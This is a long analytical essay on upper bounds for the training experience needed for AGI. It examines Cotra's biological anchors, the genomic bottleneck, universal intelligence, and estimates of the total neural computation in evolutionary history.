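# Upper bounds on the training experience needed for artificial general intelligence, and what they imply for timelines

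## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers call a forecast of its arrival a timeline, and usually state it as a probability distribution over dates. In the best-known forecasts, researchers estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then work out when some company or government could pay for it. Training also requires experience to learn from, and the amount needed is much harder to estimate.

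The gap came up in an argument over Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, usually known as Bio Anchors. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had defended the report against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. A commenter called greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, replied that the report's weakest part was its treatment of data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned by predicting the next word of written text, which is plentiful. If text carried too little signal, developers would have more computing power and no obvious use for it. A timeline therefore also needs an estimate of the data or environments that AGI requires, and greghb doubted that anybody knows what these look like. As one upper bound, greghb suggested "the complete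 history of earth since life emerged", qualified with "or something".

That is an enormous amount of experience. It helps a forecaster only if someone can quantify it and the resulting figure is an upper bound for the kind of system people are likely to build.

### How a model learns

A machine learning model turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters. A program feeds the model an input, scores the output, calculates which small change to each parameter would have improved the score, and makes those changes. It repeats this cycle, often billions of times. This procedure is usually called gradient descent. The model improves only at what raises its score, so a developer who wants a particular ability has to find inputs and a scoring method that require it.

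Those inputs can come from a dataset, which exists beforehand and does not react to the model. For a language model, the dataset is text, and the score measures how much probability the model gave to the actual next word. Inputs can also come from an environment, which is a world or task such as a game, a simulated body, or a piece of software with tests to pass. The environment rewards or penalises what the learner does, and the learner's actions affect what it sees next.

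Developers often combine training on fixed data with training in an environment. In 2020, Cotra sketched a way to automate a customer service line. The model would first learn to predict ordinary text from the internet, and then the replies of human staff in transcripts of real calls. Once it was taking calls itself, people would rate the service, a second model would learn to predict their ratings, and the first would train until it scored well. The early stages use fixed data, and the last uses an environment that includes customers.

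The example also shows that feedback can arrive at different speeds. A model learns within a word or two whether its grammar is right, but it may need the whole call to learn whether the customer's problem was solved, and a model that ran a company might wait years. Cotra uses "effective horizon length" to mean, roughly, how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

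Training experience covers everything a learning system is exposed to and gets feedback from while it is being formed. Natural selection loosely fits this description. The environment is the living world, the score is the number of surviving offspring, and the genome is what changes. The history of life can therefore be compared with a collection of text as training experience.

### Experience, computation and time

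The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP counts a total, and FLOP/s is a rate per second. Because the totals are so large, forecasters write 1e24 for a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and compare quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 1e15 FLOP/s. A person might take a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which gives a total of 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP.

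Experience is a different quantity from computation. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Cotra calculated that this is about 100 lifetimes of experience at human reading speed. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience, yet its training took only about 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of the computation in one human upbringing. AlphaStar therefore used roughly 100,000 times less computation per second of experience than a brain does. Converting a bound on one quantity into a bound on the other requires an assumption about how large the learner is.

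Calendar time is a separate measure. At 32 years to a lifetime, AlphaStar's experience amounts to 320,000 years of play, which DeepMind fitted into a research project by running many games at once. Experience that depends on slow events outside the computer can't be compressed this way. For example, a drug trial lasts as long as the patients take to respond. To turn a total in FLOP into a date, a forecaster has to add assumptions about the price of computing, budgets and how fast algorithms improve. Many forecasters include algorithmic improvement in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a stated base year.

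Forecasters have mostly chosen computation from among these quantities, partly for convenience. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, noted in a 2022 summary of Bio Anchors that computation has a standard measure, while "data" and "algorithms" do not.

### Enough and necessary

Natural selection produced human intelligence, so the experience that went into it was enough to produce general intelligence. This inference is sound but narrow. Let R(L) be the least experience from which a learner L can reach general intelligence, and let E be all the experience in the history of life. If Earth was not simply lucky, R(natural selection) is at most E. Natural selection is one of many possible learners, so the smallest value of R across all of them is also at most E. But this does not bound R for any other particular learner, such as a present-day neural network trained by gradient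 descent. That network might need twenty orders of magnitude less experience than E, or more than E, or no amount might be enough.

E was enough to produce intelligence, but it may not have been necessary. Evolution shows that variation and selection can produce intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, but not that this is the only way or the easiest. One reason to expect that evolution used more experience than necessary is that the fitness signal in nature is very noisy, as Cotra mentions. A clever animal may drown before it breeds, whereas a designer could use a less noisy test of the ability they wanted.

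The other limit is that the bound depends on the learner. A human childhood is enough to produce a capable adult, and it contains far less experience than GPT-3 had. But an infant brain does not start from random parameters. Natural selection may have given it a readiness to recognise faces, pick up language and expect objects to have edges. In the same exchange, greghb observed that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, cannot do nearly as much with a lifetime of experience as an infant brain can. A childhood's worth of experience is therefore not an upper bound for a network that starts from random parameters.

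The history of life avoids this problem because it includes the evolution of the learner. A developer could in principle reproduce both the learner and its experience by simulating natural selection, and the bound would then hold more or less by construction. But the developer would need the resources to run such a simulation and would have to know what to put in it.

### From Moravec to Bio Anchors

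The argument from evolution is older than modern machine learning. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) argued that if something has evolved, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Moravec thought the obstacle was slow hardware. The human visual system seemed to perform about 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole million-pixel image, while the PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, took 160 seconds to perform one. The machine was therefore 1.6 million times slower, and Moravec thought electronics could close a gap of about a million times in ten years.

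*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes this argument. It objects that even a billion times more processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas then available. It is easier to see now that Moravec's comparison of processing rates also leaves out training, even though a machine as fast as a brain would still have to acquire its abilities somehow.

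In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries. He concludes that AI will come unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it. Chalmers also lists ways to resist this conclusion. Evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck, and either possibility matters a good deal for any estimate of training experience. He also describes machine learning as a route that leads to AI "on exposure to the right sort of environment", and greghb was asking what sort of environment that might be.

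Shulman and Bostrom then distinguished two arguments that people had tended to conflate. On the first, evolution's success suggests that the problem is not very hard, so engineers should be able to solve it by some method. This requires considerable optimism about engineers, which has to be justified by something other than the evolutionary record. On the second, engineers could rerun the search, using evolutionary algorithms on computers fast enough to match the optimisation that natural selection carried out. Only the second argument yields a numerical estimate, because one can at least try to count the operations.

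Bio Anchors used counts like this to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra said the forecast represents this with a single trained model, "not necessarily full blown AGI", that would bring about such a change if many copies were at work everywhere. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train that model with the algorithms of 2020, and then when a project could afford it. It uses six hypotheses about the amount of computation. The lifetime anchor starts from the 1e24 FLOP of one human upbringing, which Cotra raised by a factor of about a thousand. The evolution anchor starts from all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. The other four use the formula training FLOP =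 F × H × KP^α, where F is the model's computation per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of horizon-length samples that a model of that size needs. K and α are taken from theory and from experiments on existing networks. Three of these four hypotheses assume an ordinary neural network somewhat larger than the brain, with a short, medium or long horizon. The fourth, the genome anchor, assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra weighted the six hypotheses, reserved about 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low, and combined the result with trends in prices, spending and algorithms to reach a median date of 2050.

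Cotra defines the 10% as the chance that none of the hypotheses would work out even if developers had the data and environments they needed, so it does not cover greghb's worry. The main calculation therefore assumes the experience is available and estimates the cost of processing it, although Cotra warns that datasets could limit progress in the short run.

Karnofsky defends the estimate as a bound, and *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes this case at more length. Karnofsky argues that by the time anyone can afford a brute-force route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a "soft upper bound" on the date. Yudkowsky objects, in a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that this assumes the architecture "can, in fact, work at all". In the notation above, R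 may be infinite for the network in question. The objection is strong against the hypotheses that scale up a 2020 network but much weaker against a literal rerun of evolution, since evolution did work at least once. This is the best reason for taking such an extravagant bound seriously.

Getting from the history of life to a date involves a series of steps, and an error in an early one carries through to the end:

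1. Choose a process that is known to have produced general intelligence, and decide where it starts: with the first cell, the first neuron or the birth of one person.
2. Count the computation that took place in the nervous systems involved.
3. Add the cost of simulating bodies and surroundings, which evolution had for free.
4. Check whether Earth was a lucky case. Observers only ever find themselves on planets where intelligence did evolve, however rare such planets are, and this observation selection effect could make the experience on Earth look more reliably sufficient than it was.
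5. Ask whether anyone could specify the right environment in advance, since a budget large enough to simulate a world does not tell a developer which world to simulate.
6. Convert the bound into probabilities and dates, with an allowance for data and environments that arrive later than the computing power. How far money can shorten that delay is in dispute.
7. Compare the result with the experience and computation that trained systems have needed so far.

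## Choosing a process known to have been enough

The history of life on Earth and a single childhood are both processes that ended in general intelligence, but a childhood involves far less experience. The candidate processes differ by many orders of magnitude, so the choice between them matters more than any later refinement of the count. They also assume different starting points, since each is enough only for a learner that already has what the third column of the table lists.

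| Process | What one counts | What one takes as given | Learner for which it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing | About 32 years of experience, and the computation in one brain over that time | A newborn's brain and body, carers, a language, a society | One that starts out equivalent to a newborn |
| The recorded output of human culture | Text, pictures, recordings, data | Readers who can fill in what the writers left out | People; for a network with random parameters, only experiment can tell |
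| The evolution of animals with nervous systems | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | Cells, genes, embryos that grow into bodies, a living world | Natural selection acting on very simple nerve nets |
| The whole history of life | All of that, plus some three billion years of life without neurons | A planet, its chemistry and the first cell | Natural selection acting on the first cell |
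| All computable environments, weighted by simplicity | Every environment that a program could describe | Unlimited computation | An idealised learner that nobody could build |

### One human upbringing

The lowest bound comes from a single person's upbringing. Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the 1e24 FLOP a brain performs in that time, or 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds. Counting from conception instead of birth would barely change the total. The figure is fairly secure as an estimate for people, apart from the uncertainty about how much computation a brain performs.

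Cotra does not expect an artificial network to manage on the same amount. She gives four reasons for raising the median by about three orders of magnitude, to 1e27 FLOP:

- The models of 2020 already needed more experience than a person gets in one life, although none came close to transforming the economy. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, had about 200 lifetimes of it.
- The size of a model counts twice. A larger network does more computation per second of experience, and because it has more parameters it also needs more seconds. If artificial networks have to be ten times larger than brains to do the same work, training them costs about a hundred times more.
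- Human technology compares badly with nature on manufacturing. In a brief comparison that Cotra cites, artefacts used 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. Training a model seems closer to making a brain than to running one.
- Developers would need trial and error to build in whatever head start a newborn has, or the model would need extra training to catch up.

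Cotra calls the size of the shift somewhat arbitrary. She then cut the probability on amounts of compute that were cheap in 2020, because if 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already. This moved the median to 1e28 and removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, describes the anchors as "intuitively compelling guesses", which seems fair for this anchor.

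The shifted figure of 1e27 FLOP is no longer an upper bound. The 1e24 FLOP figure is an upper bound for a newborn, because one upbringing is enough for a newborn, but 1e27 is a guess at the middle of a wide distribution for a different learner. It also allows only part of a factor of 1,000 for the newborn's head start, while all of animal evolution took about 1e41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than one upbringing. The compute needed to supply the head start could lie almost anywhere in that gap. Cotra acknowledges that she adopts the lifetime anchor only on the assumption that developers could supply the head start fairly easily, and she doubts the hypothesis as a whole.

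### The dispute over the newborn brain

Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, takes the human case more literally. In the exchange with greghb, he argued that people are a proof of concept that general intelligence does not require a lot of data or hard-to-get data, since they become generally intelligent on ordinary life experience, some books and a lot of conversation.

An obvious objection to anchoring on one human lifetime is that the brain is a very special learner. Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. As with birds and aeroplanes, evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even where a simple and wasteful one would do the job almost as well. Kokotajlo takes this as weak support for the lifetime anchor.

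But greghb made a narrower point, that Bio Anchors assumes developers start with transformers rather than with infant brains that evolution has already shaped. Karnofsky agreed. He guessed that a simple network with random parameters will not learn as efficiently as a person does, and that developers will have to train it extensively before it can. He added that this is far from obvious and that some AI scientists believe the opposite.

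The two sides are mostly answering different questions. If R again stands for the least experience a learner needs, a childhood is an upper bound on R(newborn). Kokotajlo is therefore right that R is small for at least one learner, but it does not follow that R(transformer) is small. To use the human example, a developer has to get from a transformer to something like a newborn. Kokotajlo suggests that researchers might do this by studying the brain and copying what evolution found, or that most of the brain's complexity might turn out to be unnecessary. Either could work, but as greghb pointed out, a forecast that relies on these shortcuts is a forecast about new algorithms and is no longer based on how much experience children need.

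### How much a genome can carry

Whatever head start evolution gives a newborn has to go through the genome, which is small. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds two bits per pair, or about 7.5e8 bytes in all. DNA is not the entire inheritance, since an egg cell and a womb have to turn it into a baby. But even if they contributed nine times as much information as the DNA, the total would stay under 10 gigabytes.

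Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. Specifying one connection means identifying its target among 1e11 neurons, which takes about 37 bits. A brain with 1e14 connections would need 3.7e15 bits, roughly six orders of magnitude more than the genome holds. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could encode the whole wiring diagram. A mammal's genome can only contain rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

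A set of rules can still encode a lot of behaviour. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs its own species' type of burrow. Zador therefore describes an outer loop, in which natural selection adjusts the genome over generations, and an inner loop, in which the animal learns during its life. Training an artificial network from random parameters has to do the work of both loops, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

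Cotra's genome anchor takes 7.5e8 as the number of parameters, on the idea that natural selection worked on compact genomes and never had to search through all possible brains. She allows 1e16 FLOP per second of experience and an average horizon of about five years, or 1.6e8 seconds. With one sample per parameter, the total comes to

1e16 × 1.6e8 × 7.5e8 ≈ 1e33 FLOP.

Cotra uses a fitted scaling law in place of one sample per parameter, and her median is about 3e33.

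She has several doubts about it. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter at each step, while a genome-like model would have to perform millions. To design one, researchers would need to understand how the genome builds a brain or find an equally good encoding some other way. If this were easy, they would already have done it, because it would have saved them a lot of money. Nobody knows whether gradient descent could find a good solution in the space of such models.

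Cotra finds a weaker version more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary network and the genome only indicates how much of its training must involve long horizons. She still doubts it because a mouse genome is about as large as a human one. If genome size determined how much training it takes to learn how to learn, then a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain, with an hour of experience per parameter, would have cost about $2.25 million to train in 2020. Cotra thought a model of that size might be able to learn new video games as well as a person. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex games within minutes. This evidence concerns the methods of 2020, so it is more dated than her other objections.

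A more basic problem with using the genome anchor as an upper bound is that the size of the genome measures the length of the solution evolution found, and is a poor guide to how hard that solution was to find. A six-digit safe combination takes about 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations.

An experiment on small networks shows the same gap. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 636,010 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, along with a tiny "genomic" network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The genomic network had 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, yet it could generate a large network that got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and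 98% after full training. At 1,038-fold compression, the large network still started at 79%. A network for the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for networks with internal memory, and concludes that even a strict bottleneck need not hurt performance.

So a small genome can hold a good deal of ability, but producing the digit genome took about four times as much experience as training the large network directly. Shuvaev and colleagues alternated between the two networks for 500 rounds of 10,000 images each, or 5 million presentations. Direct training took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million presentations.

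The inherited head start also didn't make the networks learn faster. On a set of colour photographs, the networks grown from a genome started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as networks with random parameters. The effect on new tasks was mixed. A digit genome slightly slowed learning on a clothing dataset, but a genome from the colour photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying every parameter did, though the genome was 92 times smaller than the full set of parameters. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why children learn so quickly. One possible reason the networks didn't learn faster is that Shuvaev and colleagues encoded only connection strengths. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that a real genome specifies the mechanisms of learning as well as innate knowledge.

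These results partly support both sides of the dispute. The information a transformer lacks could fit on a memory stick, which supports Kokotajlo's view. But nobody knows how to write it, and evolution is the only process known to have produced it.

### Listing what people learn from

Another commenter in the exchange with greghb proposed a more direct approach, which is to list a typical person's skills and experiences, since both are finite. For each skill, the researcher would use developmental psychology to find the smallest set of experiences a person needs to do the task. The researcher would then ask why AI systems can't yet learn the skill. They may never have had the relevant experiences, they may have had them but lacked a suitable architecture, or nobody may have been able to afford enough data or a large enough model. The commenter suspected that once people knew what experience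 a skill requires, a working architecture would not be very hard to find.

This would be useful to somebody who builds training environments, because it replaces a vague worry about data with a list of things to collect. But the list would be too short, because it includes only what a person needs to experience and leaves out what evolution provides. Zador mentions that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face still prefer faces the first time they see them. The list would have no entry for that preference, since nothing in the monkey's life accounts for it, but a network with random parameters would have to learn it from something. The list is therefore an upper bound only for a learner that starts out like a child, and is closer to a lower bound for an ordinary network.

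### The record of human culture

The record of human culture contains far more than one person takes in while growing up, since nobody reads more than a small fraction of it. It also includes the results of other people's experience. A chemistry textbook, for example, condenses centuries of experiments that its readers don't have to repeat.

However, writers leave out what they expect readers to know, and readers fill the gaps from their own experience. It is hard to predict how much a learner without that experience could recover from text alone. greghb used physics as an example. Some textbooks print the answers to exercises at the back, so a model that predicts those answers well must in some sense be able to do the exercises. The text contains physics, but there might be too little for a model to learn from, and greghb doubted that GPT-3 had learned it. Later language models do solve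 such exercises, although their developers no longer rely on text prediction alone.

Culture adds little to the case of a single upbringing, because it is already part of the society that surrounds a growing child. It is also known to be enough only for people, who had inherited brains and a childhood. That text is enough for a network with random parameters is a hypothesis, which developers test whenever they train a large language model. If a model reaches AGI this way, the amount of text it used becomes an upper bound, and a much tighter one than any from biology.

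### Animals, or all of life

If the count starts earlier, at the first neurons, it also includes the evolution of the newborn brain. The learner is then natural selection acting on a population of animals, and it starts from something like the randomly connected nerve net with dozens of cells that Cotra describes.

By the time neurons appeared, life had existed for roughly three billion years and had already evolved cells, genes, and a way for genes to direct an embryo's growth into a body. A developer who starts the simulation at the first neurons has to provide a substitute for these. Shuvaev and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they had to decide how their genomic network would label neurons and how its output would become a connection. A clumsier scheme might have compressed much less. An encoding in which small mutations rarely do anything useful could make simulated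 evolution far slower than evolution was on Earth.

A cautious forecaster would go back to the first cell, the bound greghb suggested. This lengthens the process by less than a factor of ten in years, but bacteria have no nervous systems, so a count of neural computation gives zero for most of the history of life. The forecaster would have to count the chemistry inside cells instead. Cotra raised a related worry about early animals, for which simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the few neurons. She made no separate estimate for this or for the precursors of neurons. Instead, she chose not to lower the evolution anchor to account for ways designers could improve on nature, such as using smaller populations, and let the two errors roughly offset each other.

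For most purposes, the first neurons are the better starting point. Much of what evolved earlier, such as DNA copying, is trivial to reproduce on a computer. Growing a nervous system from a compact genome is not, so a forecast that starts at the first neurons makes the extra assumption that this step can be reproduced too.

### Every computable environment

One can go beyond anything that has happened on Earth. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter informally defined intelligence, for people, animals and machines, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this definition exact, they had to specify which environments count and how much each one matters.

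In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. An environment qualifies if a computer program could describe its behaviour, including any probabilities, and if the total reward it pays out can never exceed 1. The score of an agent π is then

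Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every qualifying environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

One of their environments offers two actions, up and down, and gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The program for this is very short, so the environment has a large weight. An agent that only keeps statistics on how each observation and action worked out will do badly, because it doesn't take its own previous action into account. The chess computer Deep Blue scores even lower overall. It is superb at chess but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe.

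This class is attractive to a forecaster because it probably includes Earth. Legg and Hutter see no evidence that a computer could not, in principle, simulate the physical universe. If one could, the sum includes the environment that produced human intelligence and every environment that a developer could build.

But the class is infinite, so it does not give an amount of experience. No program can calculate K exactly, so one can only approximate the score. No physical learner has ever become intelligent by going through the class, either. The score also gives most of its weight to environments with short descriptions, whereas a world with weather, predators and rival tribes might need a very long one. An agent could therefore score well overall and do badly in the environments where people want to use it.

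Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and predicts 58. Legg and Hutter also point out that nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally, so some must count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The argument does seem to have a gap. Preferring simple explanations makes sense for a learner who doesn't know which world it is in, but a developer knows which world the system will have to work in and so has little reason to train it mostly on simple ones.

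### A rule for choosing

A forecaster should first ask what starting state a developer could actually supply for the learner, and then choose the smallest process known to have led from that state, or a simpler one, to general intelligence. The forecaster should count everything that happened in between.

A developer who could build the equivalent of a newborn brain, which nobody can do yet, could use one upbringing as the upper bound, at 1e24 FLOP. A developer who could build simple nerve nets and a workable genetic code for growing them could use the evolution of animals since the first neurons. None of the five processes is a proven bound for a transformer with random parameters. The evolutionary figure still applies to the project as a whole, as long as the developer could fall back on simulating evolution, including the animals' environment.

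A bad choice usually ignores the state in which the learner started. For example, an estimate might count the years of a childhood but not the process that formed the child's brain, or the bytes of a genome but not the search that produced them. Such an estimate is too low for any learner that starts with less, and it doesn't show by how much.

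## Counting the computation done by evolving brains

Forecasters estimate how much computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons by multiplying the time elapsed by a typical rate of neural computation, because nobody can measure the total. That rate depends mostly on worms and insects because there are so many of them.

### Cotra's estimate

Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumes that nervous systems appeared around the time animals split from other complex organisms, about 6e8 years ago. At about 3.15e7 seconds per year, this is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

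For the second factor she compares very small animals with very clever ones. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes, a group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*, are alive at any time. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and Cotra allows each worm 1e4 FLOP/s, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. With 1e21 worms, this comes to 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each add 7e24, which is nearly as much. But there have been billions of people for only an instant of evolutionary time, while tiny animals have probably been about as numerous throughout. She therefore lets the nematode stand for the average ancestor:

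1e16 s × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP.

The date is the most reliable of the three inputs, since an error of a factor of two would hardly change the total. The population could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The figure for each worm is even less certain, because it roughly equates operations per second with the number of synapses. If simulating a synapse took 100 operations per second, the total would be 1e43. Cotra writes that she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them. Elsewhere in the same document she uses 3e24 FLOP/s for all our ancestors together, which would give a total of 3e40.

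Living nematodes are also only distant cousins of people, and nearly all the computation in their nervous systems went into selecting better nematodes. Including them makes sense for an upper bound on the whole process, since worms were part of the world in which our ancestors evolved, but it gives a generous estimate of the search that led to people.

Besides making up for the neural precursors and DNA she left out, Cotra had two reasons for not lowering the figure. First, her hypothesis of an ordinary neural network with a long horizon already had a median of 1e38 FLOP, and it would be strange to put a hypothesis about a less efficient search below that. Second, she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that a developer would need much more computation than evolution used. She therefore put 1e41 FLOP in the middle of a wide distribution, with a standard deviation of about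 five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. This estimate excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons. They reasoned that the part of an evolutionary algorithm that uses the most computation is usually the fitness function, the test that determines which candidates survive. For intelligence, this test would plausibly involve simulating a brain while it develops, learns and thinks.

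The estimate starts from 1e19 insects, each assumed to have the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 1e24. Multiplying by ten to account for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals gives 1e25 neurons, which is deliberately high. A honeybee has almost a million neurons and an ant 250,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 1e7 of them, with fewer than 1e18 neurons altogether.

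Shulman and Bostrom then asked how fast a computer would have to be to run a billion years of this in a single year. The required rate is 1e25 neurons × the cost of one neuron × 1e9. Multiplying by the 3.15e7 seconds in a year turns the rate into a total. Their costs per neuron give these results:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run, FLOP/s | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
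| High-level model that treats neurons in groups | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2e6 | 1.2e40 | 4e47 |
| Detailed model of each neuron's parts | 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 | 1.2e43 to 1.2e44 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

They give a range of 1e31 to 1e44. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. A figure of 1e31 would allow each simulated neuron only one operation every 17 minutes.

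Correcting the slip strengthens one of their conclusions, that a century of progress at the rate of the time would not close the gap. The fastest computer in the world then ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. At that pace, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude and brings the fastest computer to 1e31, exactly the lower end they printed. A century might just be enough to reach the printed figure, but it would fall about 20 years short of the corrected 1e34.

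The units are also easy to confuse. Shulman and Bostrom's range of 1e31 to 1e44 is a rate of computation, although at one point they describe it as the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past. Cotra's 1e41 is a total, so comparing the two directly makes her figure look close to the top of their range. Converted to total FLOP, their range is 3e41 to 4e51, and her figure is just below the bottom.

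Most of the disagreement is about how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Cotra's worms, at 302 neurons each, have about 3e23 neurons in all, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count, and she uses about a third of their time span. She assumes 1e4 FLOP/s per worm, or about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's neurons would have done 1e43 FLOP. Differences in time and animal numbers therefore account for a factor of about 100, and the level of detail can add more than eight orders of magnitude.

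The simpler models seem more relevant to AI. Biologists build the detailed ones to study how a neuron works, while an AI developer only needs something that does the same job. Cotra makes a similar assumption in estimating 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain, which is about 1e4 FLOP/s for a neuron with thousands of synapses. On that assumption, 1e41 FLOP is a reasonable estimate for the neural computation alone, though the true amount could easily be a hundred times larger.

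### An energy check and a misquoted date

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to check the figure another way. They converted the energy that Earth receives to FLOP at the efficiency of the human body or the human brain. This gave 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, which they describe as upper bounds because most living things should process information less efficiently than humans.

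The agreement with Cotra is less reassuring than it looks. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 1e15 FLOP/s it performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 6e40 FLOP takes roughly 1e27 joules. By the figures in Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, photosynthesis captures between 1e14 and 1e15 watts, so plants and microbes would collect this much energy in less than 400,000 years, and animals have existed for 600 million years. The total is as low as 6e40 FLOP only if nervous systems received less than a thousandth of the captured energy. They may have, but the estimate then depends on that share, because the supply of sunlight alone would allow much more computation.

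Ahuja and Schmidt also misquote Cotra's estimate. They list her first input as neurons that developed 1e9 years ago, "or 1E16 seconds". Her date is 6e8 years ago, and 1e9 years is about 3e16 seconds. Cotra partly invites the mistake by mentioning a billion years of evolutionary history shortly after giving the shorter figure. The product is still 1e41 because both versions use 1e16 seconds, but somebody who corrected only the conversion would get 3e41. Such summaries also tend to present the anchor as a ceiling, which is a more consequential error. Cotra did not treat it as one, so she reserved 10% probability for larger requirements.

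### Organisms, cells and chemistry

Evolution's search can also be measured by the number of creatures that have lived on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough 2004 estimate of between 1e30 and 1e40. Baum argued that evolution could not have searched the space of genomes by brute force. A sequence as long as the human genome has 4^(3e9) possible versions, a number with about 1.8 billion digits, so 1e40 trials would cover practically none of them. Selection must have reached humans through a long series of intermediate forms, each good enough to survive. A developer who reran the process would need a similar series, and how likely that is depends partly on how lucky Earth was.

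More recent work estimates that 1e39 to 1e40 cells have ever lived, which is at the top of Baum's range. Nearly all of them were single-celled organisms without anything like a brain. If a nematode lives for about a week and 1e21 are alive at a time, then about 3e31 have lived since the first neurons evolved, fewer than one for every ten million cells. Each worm would have performed about 6e9 FLOP in its life, a negligible amount for a modern computer, so the evolution anchor is large almost entirely because of the number of lives.

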